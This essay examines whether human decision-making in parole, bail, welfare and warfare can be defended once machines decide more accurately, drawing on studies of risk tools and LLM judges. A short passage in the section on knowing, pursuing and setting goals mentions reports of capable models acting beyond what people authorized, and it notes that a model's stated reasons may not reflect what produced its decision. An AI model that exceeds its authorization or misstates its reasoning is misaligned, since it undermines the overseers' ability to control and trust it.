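# Can human judgment be defended once machines decide better?

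## The question and the terms it needs

A right to a human decision is a moral or legal claim to have a person, and not only a machine, decide one's case. The debate covers prison sentences, parole, welfare, medical treatment, hiring and the use of force in war. Governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some version of the right, according to *The right to human decision*, a paper on the main proposals. People usually defend the right by arguing that humans decide well, because they know what a decision is for and notice when it goes wrong. That defence is vulnerable because machines may come to do both better. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, ask why the European Union's data protection law should restrict automated decisions if they are more accurate and quicker than human ones.

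### A parole hearing

Parole is supervised release before the end of a prison sentence. A board usually grants or refuses it after a hearing. The Lens' *Hearing at Loyola gives a rare look ‘behind the curtain’* (2026) describes a session in New Orleans held by three members of Louisiana's board. They questioned prisoners by video about accountability, rehabilitation and their plans, and announced each decision on the spot. Bobby Wallace, a former prisoner in the audience, recalled realizing that "your life is in somebody else's hands" at his own hearing.

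Many prisoners in Louisiana can no longer get a parole hearing, because a 2024 law allows one only for those whom a computerized scoring system called TIGER rates as low risk. Verite News and ProPublica reported the case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 who uses a wheelchair. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him that a moderate score had made him ineligible. In 2021 the board had heard Alonzo Allen, who had the same score and a similar criminal history. One board member, Alvin Roche', asked him whether TIGER might be wrong. Allen said it was, the warden spoke up for him, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was driving a truck for a living and had not violated his parole.

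Alexander received a machine decision, meaning one whose content an automated system settles, with no person judging the case before it takes effect. He was also its decision-subject, the person whose case is decided, a term that appears in the title of the philosophical paper *What we owe to decision-subjects*. With machine assistance, a person still decides. British probation officers, for example, now use transcription software to speed up their part in an early release scheme, as The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026) reports. Assistance can be hard to distinguish from a machine decision. EPIC's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Sidesteps Important Algorithmic Justice Issue* (2022) concerns a human parole board that repeatedly refused a man parole based on a risk tool whose workings the board would not disclose.

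TIGER is too easy to criticize to be a good test of whether human judgment can be defended. It mostly counts facts about the prisoner's past, such as his age at first arrest, and nothing he does in prison to reform himself can improve his score. Its developers built it to match prisoners with counselling and training, and legislators later used it to screen prisoners for release. A better example has to be imagined. Suppose a prisoner midway through a long sentence, with an old parole violation and a list of completed courses, applies for release. Either a panel of three people hears him, or a machine considers the same file and testimony, and its ruling takes effect without anyone else judging the case.

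### Two arguments from better decisions

An instrumental argument for the panel holds that humans should decide because their decisions turn out better. It comes in two main forms.

The argument from goal appreciation is that people understand what a decision is meant to achieve, so they can see when following a rule would defeat that purpose. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of a system that determined who would get a state-provided caregiver. The form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee. Anyone who knew why the form asked about feet would have seen that the answer, though true, understated the person's need for care.

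The argument from error detection concerns mistakes in the particular case or in the data behind it. In another example from the chapter, an applicant meeting a loan officer in person can point out a false entry in the credit file, while an automated application may offer no place to do so. Roche's question to Allen also falls under this argument.

Members of the public reason in much the same way. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants asked about human and automated decisions valued human judgment because people can grasp nuance, grey areas and individual circumstances. One participant wanted someone to consider that a mortgage applicant who looks high-risk because of their past may be in a better position now.

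All of this could be true today and false in a few years. The two textbook examples involve software that applies fixed rules and accepts one kind of answer per field. A system that can read the assessor's notes does not have that particular weakness. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) write that decisions about human beings involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are "not yet prepared to make", and may never be. With "yet", they concede that this could change. The next section examines the evidence on whether machines have caught up, but the logical problem exists either way. Someone who wants humans to decide because they decide better has accepted that the better decider should decide, so if machines become better, the same principle favors machines. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), the law professor Aziz Huq holds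 that flawed automation is a reason to build better machines, not to bring back people, unless machine errors are beyond remedy in a way that human errors are not.

### Three steps

We can see how much of the defence depends on human performance by changing the machine in the parole example three times and noting which arguments the defender loses each time.

At step one, the machine reaches the same verdict as the panel in every case. Panels differ, however. A later analysis by ProPublica and Verite News found that two members of the Louisiana board had voted for release in about 21 percent of their cases, while the chair had done so at nearly twice that rate. The machine is therefore assumed to match whichever panel would have sat that day. The defender can no longer claim that the panel gets better results, but he can still object to how the machine reaches its verdicts. Afrouzi (2024)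 makes this objection to AI judges in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, arguing that even an accurate prediction of what a good judge would decide would come from correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Part of that worry is about reliability. Software that grades essays by their vocabulary may agree with teachers for years and then give top marks to well-worded nonsense. But step one stipulates that the machine matches the panel even in unusual cases, which rules out that worry. If the objection survives, it must be as a claim that the way a verdict is reached matters in itself.

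At step two, the machine makes fewer errors than the panel. Errors in parole come in two kinds, releasing someone who should have stayed and keeping someone who should have gone, and only the first is easy to see. CalMatters' *Many California prisoners get a second chance* (2026) cites a reoffending rate below 3 percent among released prisoners as evidence that California's commissioners take care. They may well do so, but a board that refused nearly everybody could also have a low rate, since the rate doesn't count prisoners wrongly kept inside. (California's board found 39 percent of applicants suitable in 2018 and fewer than 25 percent in 2025, and no expert CalMatters spoke to could name a single cause.) Suppose, then, that the machine makes fewer errors of both kinds, and that it catches false entries in the file so reliably that a human checker would add more mistakes than he removed.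 Without this last condition, the argument from error detection would still hold, because even a worse judge can catch some of the machine's mistakes if his own fall in different cases.

Step two removes one of the defender's arguments and also leaves the defender with harms to justify. Whoever keeps the panel now keeps some people in prison who should be at home, and releases some who will hurt somebody. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh, who sees little reason to prefer human judges once somebody has shown that their work is worse.

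The remaining instrumental reply is that errors are judged by some measure, which may be a poor stand-in for the goal. Designers often use arrests to measure crime, although many crimes never lead to an arrest and the police choose whom to arrest. Besides preventing crime, parole also gives prisoners a reason to better themselves and helps them return to ordinary life under supervision. A machine could forecast arrests very well without accounting for other crimes or for parole's other purposes.

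Step three closes this gap by adding that the machine also understands better than the panel what parole is for. Some readers will object to the word "understands". *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a language model's judgment as merely a linguistic prediction, with no values or goals behind it and nothing at stake for the model if it errs. Step three is compatible with that view, because "understands" can mean only that the machine's rulings serve the purposes of parole better than the panel's would, in both routine and unforeseen cases, and that it flags the rules that would defeat those purposes. Someone who still insists that real understanding is missing must be claiming either that the lack will show up in bad rulings, which step three excludes, or that it matters even though it never shows up in a ruling. The second is a serious,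 non-instrumental claim.

### Holding the verdict fixed

A thing has instrumental value when it is worth having for what it brings about, and non-instrumental value when it is worth having apart from that. The philosopher John Tasioulas, in an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, gives trial by jury as an example of the second. He argues that people support it even if a trial by experts would yield better decisions, because they value the process of being tried by their peers. A non-instrumental defence of human judgment likewise holds that humans should decide even where their decisions turn out no better than a machine's, or worse.

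In practice the two kinds of reason occur together, so we need a test to separate them. The test is to assume that a human and a machine would reach the same verdict, then ask whether letting the machine decide would still deny anyone something they are owed. It comes from the philosopher Christine Susienka's argument in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that handing high-stakes decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity even if the AI consistently reaches the same conclusions as human experts.

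Pearl Wise, a former member of the Louisiana board, told ProPublica that prisoners "deserve that opportunity to show they've changed". This could mean that a board which doesn't listen will misjudge people, or that the prisoner is owed the opportunity whatever the board would have concluded. If a machine has already correctly determined that the prisoner has changed and ordered his release, does he still deserve a chance to show it? Someone who says no was defending accuracy all along, while someone who says yes is defending something that no improvement in accuracy will supply, and needs to explain what it is. The mortgage remark is a weaker defense of human judgment than it first appears, because much of what sounds like a plea for compassion is a request for a better forecast.

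In this test, "verdict" includes everything that follows from it. If hearings before people lead prisoners to behave better, or leave the public more willing to obey the law, those are results too. A defender who relies on them is still making an instrumental argument, though a broader one than the claim that panels rule more accurately. "Anyone" is also unrestricted, so the missing thing might be owed to the prisoner, to his victim, or to the people who would otherwise have done the judging.

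A feeling that something is missing is not enough to pass the test. Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new country in which a language model called Judge.AI, far better than the median federal judge at interpreting legal texts, replaces every judge and lawyer. The thought experiment is aimed at textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a law as written. By their own theory they ought to welcome the machine, but Kieffaber bets that they won't. Kieffaber may be right, but such reluctance can have several sources. Some people will be responding to a real loss, while others don't believe the stipulation that the machine is better and keep picturing one that makes mistakes.

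Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, answers the test with a plain no. He argues that we should in principle accept software as a judge if it can write persuasive opinions that regularly beat those of human judges in competition, and if its operators can secure it against hacking, whether or not its opinions stem from human judgment. This is a stricter standard than matching verdicts, since an opinion also contains reasons. The test therefore doesn't help a defender against Volokh if the defender's objection is that machines can't write good reasons.

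If the answer is yes, on the other hand, people lose something by handing decisions to machines, but how much they lose remains open. Susienka accepts that AI might sometimes be the best option all things considered, provided that people understand what they are giving up.

### Three conclusions a defender might want

Suppose something is missing. It does not follow that the panel must stay, and defenders of human judgment want rather different things.

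The most demanding conclusion is that humans must decide. A machine decision on parole would then be wrong even if the prisoner asked for it and the voters approved. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum similarly believed that no computer should be allowed to make certain decisions.

A defender of human judgment might want only that people be able to demand a human decision. The decision-subject could then insist on this right or waive it. In the Schmidt Sciences interview, Tasioulas presents the right to a human decision as one expression of Weizenbaum's thesis, and he stresses that it is a right to have a human decide in the first place, rather than a right of appeal. But if people can waive this right, as they can many others, a computer decides whenever they do, which Weizenbaum's thesis rules out. Some prisoners would have reason to waive it. According to ProPublica, Louisiana's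 board has released just over a quarter of eligible prisoners under the present governor, compared with about half before. Susienka, who argues for a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, would still let people have AI judges if they prefer them, and mentions those who have suffered a pattern of biased treatment.

The most modest conclusion is that a community may let humans decide if it chooses. A state that kept its parole panel would then wrong nobody, even though a machine would make fewer mistakes, and a state that adopted the machine might wrong nobody either. This conclusion needs much less argument, but after step two it still needs some. A prisoner whom the panel wrongly holds can object that his neighbours' preference for human judges is a poor reason to keep him locked up, and a defender of even the modest conclusion has to answer that objection.

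A person can also care about what is missing when machines decide and still reject a right to a human decision. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reviews the motives behind that right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all counts. He proposes that the law should foster human agency by other means instead of protecting human decisions.

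Four defences are meant to pass the fixed-verdict test. The defence from respect holds that the prisoner is owed recognition respect, which a machine cannot give. This is Stephen Darwall's term for the respect owed to someone simply as a person, whatever his merits. The defence from consideration holds that the prisoner is owed attention to his own case and reasons for the outcome. The defence from an equal hearing adds that whoever judges him must be someone who could in turn be judged under the same rules, a condition called role reversibility. The defence from responsibility holds that officials and citizens who hand their judgments to machines give up part of their self-government and their answerability. Answerability means being open to a demand to justify a decision and able to answer for that decision as one's own.

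## How well machines now grasp the purpose of a decision and catch errors

Steps two and three of the parole example assumed a machine that makes fewer mistakes than the panel and serves the purposes of parole better. Real systems come much closer to this for some kinds of decision than for others. Most of the evidence comes from courts, with a little from child welfare and medicine, and much of it concerns software that is several years old.

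### People who catch the machine's mistakes

A software fault in Pennsylvania produced some of the best evidence that people notice when a machine goes wrong. In August 2016 Allegheny County gave its child-abuse hotline staff a risk tool to help them decide which calls to investigate. The tool searches county records on everyone connected with a call, estimates each child's chance of removal from home and of another hotline call, and displays the highest result as a score from 1 to 20. If the removal score reached 18, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the call.

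The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, which made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used data on 11,802 calls to compare the corrected scores with what the hotline workers had seen and done. The workers ordered an investigation in 66 percent of all cases labelled mandatory, but in only 57 percent of those where the label was wrong. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those the tool had underestimated and around 30 percent of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of the underestimated group, against 15 percent of the others, so the hotline workers seem to have picked the right cases.

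"Wrong" in this study means different from the tool's own corrected score, so the study can't show that the staff judged risk better than a working version of the tool would have. The staff also had information that the tool lacked, since they had heard the call and could look up the correct records. They had learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether later recruits would do as well. Even the faulty tool may have helped, since the share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63 percent before its arrival to 56 percent afterwards.

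Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, give a reason to expect that people would keep an advantage even if the data were clean. They hold that emotion is part of moral reasoning and can improve a decision as well as spoil it. They also point out that many decisions about people involve values with no common scale. A college, for example, wants to treat applicants consistently, but it also wants to make exceptions for unusual people and admit a varied class. They think machines are good at consistency but struggle to balance it with other goals. Similarly, in sentencing, an algorithm can estimate the chance that someone will reoffend but can't determine how much that chance should count.

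This describes scoring software well, but it is less clearly true of large language models, which can take in letters and testimony and discuss how much weight reoffending should have. Being able to discuss such things does not mean they weigh them well.

### Bail, and the judges who override

The case against human judges relies heavily on bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand cases from New York City. They estimated that it could cut missed court dates by up to a quarter while jailing the same number of people, or jail about 40 percent fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

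To get these figures, the researchers had to work around a gap in the data, since nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come back to court. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. The researchers therefore started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. The algorithm then chose more of these people to jail until its jailing rate equalled that of a stricter judge. The researchers could then compare how many released defendants failed to appear under the algorithm and under the stricter judge, without guessing about anyone who had never been released.

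This was a simulation, and results in working courts have been much less impressive. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, risk tools for pretrial decisions reduced jailing slightly or not at all, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed the recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm, and they seemed to make more use of relevant information it didn't have and to overreact less to dramatic events.

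The average judge in this study offers little support for human judgment, but the best judges had an advantage that came partly from temperament and partly from information. The hotline staff had extra information too. An advantage that depends on hearing things the machine doesn't hear will shrink once someone gives the machine a transcript, and in the parole example the machine already considers the same file and testimony as the panel. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) makes a similar case for letting people override a rule when errors in the data or unusual facts make it unreliable. That is a good reason for overrides today, but it will weaken with each kind of fact that machines learn to handle. The same paper cites evidence that judges may already decide in ways that resemble a simple algorithm, which would weaken the claim that they fit every ruling to the person in front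 of them.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people using AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mostly in tasks that involved choosing between options. Combining the two brought gains where people alone outperformed the AI, because people were then better at knowing when to trust it. The experiments were all published between 2020 and 2023, and as machines improve, people will outperform them in fewer tasks.

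A trial with 50 doctors followed the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) asked the doctors to diagnose patients from written case histories, half using GPT-4 and half using their usual reference works. The two groups scored about the same, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only the reference works. Diagnosing from a written history doesn't involve examining a patient or deciding what to ask, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 was the better doctor.

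### A rule's text and its purpose

Goal appreciation is harder to test than forecasting. Experimenters have mostly tested it with cases where a rule's wording and purpose conflict. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because noisy pets disturb the customers. A blind man who brings a well-trained guide dog violates the wording but not the purpose, and a woman who brings a squawking parrot does the reverse. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people and four language models whether the characters in stories like these had broken the rule. Some of the stories had been online for years, but the researchers wrote the others after the models' training data ended, so that no model could have memorized the answers.

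Both the wording and the purpose affected the models' answers much as they affected people's, in the new stories as well as the old. People gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new stories, which nobody had predicted, and every model did the same. Nunes and colleagues went on to test 13 models in all and found that rewording the instructions made little difference to these results.

This is strong evidence against the idea that machines can only apply rules literally. A current language model reading the assessor's form about the amputee's feet would probably notice the problem. But each story states the purpose of the rule outright, whereas a parole board has to work out what its statute is for, perhaps from decades of amendments by people who wanted different things.

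*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how several models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The best of them, including GPT-4.1, wrote rulings that could pass for professional work at first glance, but the examiners concluded that the rulings missed the purposive and contextual side of judicial reasoning. When another model marked the papers, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, although all of these models are old by now.

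Newer models come much closer to what courts do. For *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries and had lawyers write three judgments for each. One recorded what the court had decided, another applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and a third argued from the story of the case on unsupported legal grounds. For 128 of these cases, the researchers gave models the evidence, the candidate statutes and some comparable precedents, but not the outcome. They measured which of the three judgments each answer was closest to in type of outcome and length of sentence.

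Four commercial models came closest to the court's own judgment in 84 to 94 percent of the cases. On a stricter test, GPT-5.6 gave exactly the same sentence as the court 85 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 68 percent of the time. When the commercial models missed, they tended to apply the statute rigidly, as GPT-5.6 did in seven of its eight misses. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the court far less often and more often erred in the opposite direction, relying on grounds that the record did not support. The cases came from publicly released recordings, so some models may have been trained on them, even though the researchers had changed the names. The test also cannot show a model doing better than the court, because a model that disagreed with a court's mistake would lose a point.

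### Is a rule-follower a good judge?

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case came in four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or not, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings, while sympathy had no effect. The judges showed the opposite pattern. The model behaved like the law students who had also taken part in the earlier experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it act more like a judge, but none worked.

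A follow-up used disputes in which a court must decide which jurisdiction's law applies. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules without a mistake. He suggested that such rigidity might be a weakness. Law students also apply the law rigidly, he said, and he asked whether people would want them to be judges.

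The comparison with students is less damaging than it sounds. Students would make poor judges for many reasons, such as never having run a courtroom, but their respect for precedent may not be one of them. A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, observed that the result shows either how fallible human judges are or how wise. To show that the judges were wise, a defender would need evidence that their sympathy responded to something the law on war crimes is meant to achieve, since it could just as well have been the kind that a good lawyer knows how to arouse. The model's obedience doesn't show that it understood the law's purpose either, because a system that understood only the rule would have ruled the same way.

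Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran a larger test in which the law conflicted with justice in the particular case. They collected about 50,000 decisions from three models, members of the public, and legal professionals, including judges. People tended to balance law and justice, while the models followed whichever one the instructions mentioned and largely disregarded the other. Asking the models to give reasons made little difference, but asking them to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own made them somewhat less rigid.

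GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to lack a good judge's sense of balance under these instructions, but they became more flexible when asked for a prediction. This suggests that they had learned more about how judges balance law and justice than they used when deciding. More recent models in the Tu study came near the court's judgment in most cases where applying the statute rigidly would have given a different result. Whether more flexibility would be an improvement depends on the area of law. Someone checking whether he qualifies for a pension probably wants an official who applies the rules strictly, unless those rules exclude him by accident.

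### Knowing a goal, pursuing it and setting it

The phrase "understands what the decision is for" conflates knowing a goal, being disposed to pursue it and having the authority to set it. A clerk who has worked for a parole board for twenty years may know exactly what parole is for, yet handle the files in whatever way lets him leave earliest. Even if he does the job well, he has no authority to decide that the purpose of parole is now to save money.

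The experiments with dogs and parrots test knowledge, and they show that a model can apply a rule in light of its purpose once someone has stated that purpose. The results from Katz and Zamir have more to do with disposition, since what the models pursued depended on a line in their instructions. That is partly reassuring, because a government could tell a machine which considerations to weigh. But it also means that the machine's rulings depend on how well someone drafted the instructions, including for cases the drafter never thought of.

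Several reports in 2026 described highly capable models acting beyond what people had authorized. Such models can usually state what a task is for, so understanding a goal does not guarantee that a system will stick to it.

We also can't find out what a system is pursuing by reading its explanations. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner, in his lecture, named this as one of the main obstacles to AI judges, because the reasons a model offers may not be what produced its decision. The same is true of human judges, as he and many legal scholars have long maintained, but we have long experience with human judges and some idea of how their stated reasons usually differ from their real ones. The safest evidence of a machine's disposition would be a long record of rulings in varied conditions, including some where it had no sign that anyone was testing it. Step three of the parole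 example assumes that the machine has the right disposition, which an exam score can't establish.

Authority is a separate matter, because no amount of skill confers it. Even a machine that pursued the goals of parole perfectly would not settle who may decide what those goals are, which is a question about self-government.

### What counts as an error

So far "better" has mostly meant "makes fewer errors", which requires a standard for what counts as an error. In some decisions that standard is easy to find, such as whether a defendant comes to court on the day.

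This is harder with the hotline tool, which was meant to protect children from abuse and neglect. No database records abuse directly, so the designers trained the tool to predict removals from home and further calls, which are actions by officials and neighbours. If officials remove children from poor families too readily, a tool that predicts removals perfectly will reflect that habit. The follow-up evidence in favour of the staff has a similar limit. Visiting social workers offered services to more of the families the staff had picked out, but this measures agreement between two groups of officials.

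When a parole board refuses to release a prisoner, he has no chance to show that he would have stayed out of trouble. Kleinberg and colleagues got round this problem for bail because more lenient judges released people whom others would have jailed. If a state handed all its parole decisions to one machine, nobody would release the people it refused, and after a few years there would be no fresh evidence on whether it was right to refuse them. The variation between judges looks unfair, but it made the check on bail decisions possible. A state could replace that variation by releasing a few refused prisoners at random, though the newspapers would probably attack the policy once one of them committed a crime.

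Solove and Matsumi add that the decision affects the outcome being predicted. Whether somebody reoffends depends partly on how long he spent in prison, whom he met there and whether he learned a trade. A forecast that somebody will reoffend can therefore make it more likely that he does, if it leads to a longer sentence.

These difficulties stem from a disagreement about purposes. Take a man who killed someone at 19 and is now 60, ill and harmless. Keeping him in prison is a mistake if parole exists to protect the public and reward reform, but not if he still deserves the remaining years as punishment. A machine and a parole panel could agree on every fact about him, including his chance of reoffending, and still decide differently, and which one was wrong would depend on the purpose of parole. Solove and Matsumi conclude that a guilty verdict can be correct or incorrect, but that there may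 be no correct length for a sentence.

Defenders of human judgment like this argument, but they should be careful with it, because if no standard exists for a good sentence, nobody can show that either machines or humans give better ones. That undermines the instrumental argument for judges as well as the one against them. A defender can recognize a terrible sentence without a complete theory of good ones, but such cases are also the ones on which people and machines could most easily be compared. Where reasonable people differ, the defender has to say why a human should make the choice even though it can't be shown to be the better one. Posner says of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it," which may be right but is not a preference based on accuracy.

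### One mistake, many times over

Even if a machine makes fewer errors than people do, the consistency of its errors remains a practical worry. Human errors are scattered. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a 2011 finding that the share of favorable parole rulings fell steadily as a session went on and recovered after the judges' meal breaks. Critics have disputed that result, partly because the order of the cases wasn't random, but nobody doubts that panels vary. A machine that misreads a certain kind of file, however, will misread it every time. Solove and Matsumi therefore consider consistent bias worse than the inconsistent bias of many separate people.

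Suppose 100 prisoners all ought to be released and can apply once a year, and each human panel wrongly refuses 30 percent of applicants purely by chance. After one hearing 30 are still in prison, after two 9, and after three about 3. Now suppose a machine wrongly refuses only 10, but because of something in their files that will not change. The same 10 then stay in prison every year.

| Prisoners wrongly held after | Human panels | Machine |
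|---|---|---|
| first hearing | 30 | 10 |
| second hearing | 9 | 10 |
| third hearing | about 3 | 10 |

Over the three years, the panels still do more harm in total, with about 42 wrongful prisoner-years against the machine's 30, but by the fifth year the machine's total is higher. Under the machine, the 10 prisoners also gain nothing by applying again. However, yearly panels give a prisoner who really is dangerous a new chance each year to meet a lenient panel, and the machine removes that risk.

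Letting people appeal a machine's decision to a different machine helps only if the second machine makes different mistakes, and there is some evidence that it might not. *Generative Gap Filling* reports that models from different families gave similar answers to legal questions on which people disagreed much more, and that changing the settings and prompts didn't alter this. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with human participants on 25 questions about whether some conduct was legally reasonable. The models broadly tracked the human answers, but their answers were more alike, they sometimes turned a flexible standard into a fixed rule, and they tended to favor governments and corporations. In parole and welfare cases, the other side is nearly always the government, so the same leaning, if it carried over, would count against almost everyone whose case was being decided.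 Agreement isn't itself a fault, though, since the models may agree because they are right.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that in judicial tasks, models were less swayed than people by prestige, but more prone to see victims as virtuous because they were victims. The results varied between models and between runs of the same model. A court that wanted scattered errors could use these differences, or could build several systems on different principles.

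A consistent fault is also easier to fix. Allegheny County could recalculate every affected score once it had found the problem, but nobody can do the same for decisions a judge made while tired. The risk of repeated mistakes is therefore a good reason to have outside checks, use varied systems and keep some people who review cases independently. It doesn't give the person affected by a decision a claim to a human in particular, because his protection comes from a second opinion that doesn't share the first one's blind spots.

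### Where machines already decide better

The premise that machines decide better is strongest for forecasts made from records, where the outcome comes soon and everyone agrees what it is. The standard example is predicting whether a defendant will return to court. The premise now looks similarly strong for applying settled legal rules to agreed facts, at least in experiments, and for diagnosing from a written history. It ought to hold for many questions of welfare eligibility too, since the regulations usually contain an answer.

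The premise that machines decide better fails when the decisive facts never reach the machine, or reach it with errors it can't detect. This is why the hotline staff were useful, and the few judges who beat the bail algorithm. The premise also fails for many of the cheaper open-weight models, which a government short of money might well choose. The formalism of the commercial models is harder to classify, because it is a failing in some decisions and a virtue in others.

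Machine decisions on parole and sentencing mostly can't be tested at present. Existing studies can measure whether a machine agrees with a court or predicts arrests, but not whether it gives a just sentence or recognizes a prisoner who has really changed but whom every panel would have refused. Better models won't solve this, because there is no agreed standard and, for those who stay in prison, no outcome to compare with it.

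## Dignity and respect for the person judged

The defence of human judgment based on respect concerns something a prisoner is owed whatever the parole decision, so making a parole machine more accurate would not answer it. Opponents of autonomous weapons were the first to work out this argument in detail, and they had to answer people who thought machines would kill more lawfully than soldiers.

### Death by algorithm

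Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The laws of war require fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians, and forbid attacks likely to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might follow these laws better than soldiers do. He proposed building the laws into a weapon's software, which would block any forbidden attack. Amanda Sharkey explains in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019) that supporters also expect fewer casualties, because such a weapon would aim more accurately and wouldn't need to protect itself. For instance, a frightened soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a civilian may shoot at once, while a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first.

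Christof Heyns, who opposed these weapons, used that example himself. As the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, he accepted in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that humans are not always better than machines at picking out civilians. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he added that machines would comply with the targeting rules in more and more situations, and that commanders may have a duty to use technology that improves targeting. He still concluded that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy, even if it could save many lives. He took a similar view of unmanned weapons in police work. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), some governments have adopted his reasoning in arms-control talks.

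Heyns believed that what he called "death by algorithm" wrongs its victim in two ways. The target becomes a mere object, with no chance of appealing to the humanity of his enemy. Also, nobody has decided to kill him and accepted the burden of his death as their own. The philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion from the nature of law. The rules of war need interpretation, unlike the rules of chess, and Asaro thinks they give human beings a duty to reach an informed judgment before taking a life. In his view, people can't pass that duty to a machine, however well it performs.

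The lost chance to appeal matters less once we apply the fixed-verdict test. Suppose a robot and a soldier would each shoot the same man at the same moment. If the soldier might have relented, the two verdicts aren't the same, and the objection is that robots show too little mercy. A designer could perhaps fix that by building a robot that spares more people than soldiers do. If the soldier would certainly have fired, an appeal to him would have achieved nothing. Heyns's complaint about responsibility survives the test, because when the robot fires, nobody has taken on the burden of the death, even if a soldier would have killed the man too.

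But the same complaint could be made about older weapons. A gun crew shelling a wood knows nothing about the individual men among the trees, and Heyns himself notes that the laws of war let commanders attack people as members of a category. A person decides to shell the wood, just as a person decides to release an autonomous weapon, and the two differ in degree, by how much they know about whom they will kill and when. Human Rights Watch objects instead that the machine can't understand or respect the value of a life, and *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) argues that this matters "even if humans are not ideal actors". An artillery shell can't understand the value of life either, but unlike an autonomous weapon, it doesn't choose its target.

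### Doubts within the campaign

Sharkey, a computer scientist, supports a ban on autonomous weapons but doubts that dignity is the best reason for one. War in general and chemical weapons also seem to violate dignity, and remote-controlled missiles can keep a whole population in dread even though a person fires them. Sharkey also finds no agreement on what "dignity" means. When scientists called for a boycott of the South Korean university KAIST, its president promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Sharkey observes that the promise left it unclear what other research the university would avoid. She also discusses the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who denies that a machine's decision to kill is in itself demeaning to civilians but agrees that the terror of living under such weapons could violate their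 dignity.

Sharkey is most convinced by arguments about what machines can't do now or in the foreseeable future, such as reliably telling a civilian from a combatant. These arguments are instrumental, and an assumption like step two of the parole example would remove them. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn campaigners that if the weapons are unlawful because they can't tell civilians from combatants, they become acceptable once they can. That may happen soon for some uses. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) contrasts picking out fighters in a crowded city with defending a ship against incoming aircraft, which a machine could much more easily do within the law.

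Rosert and Sauer would therefore put dignity first. But an argument that can't go out of date can still be unsound. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, points out that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. Even Sparrow, who defends a ban in *Robots and respect*, thinks the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed.

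### What dignity can mean

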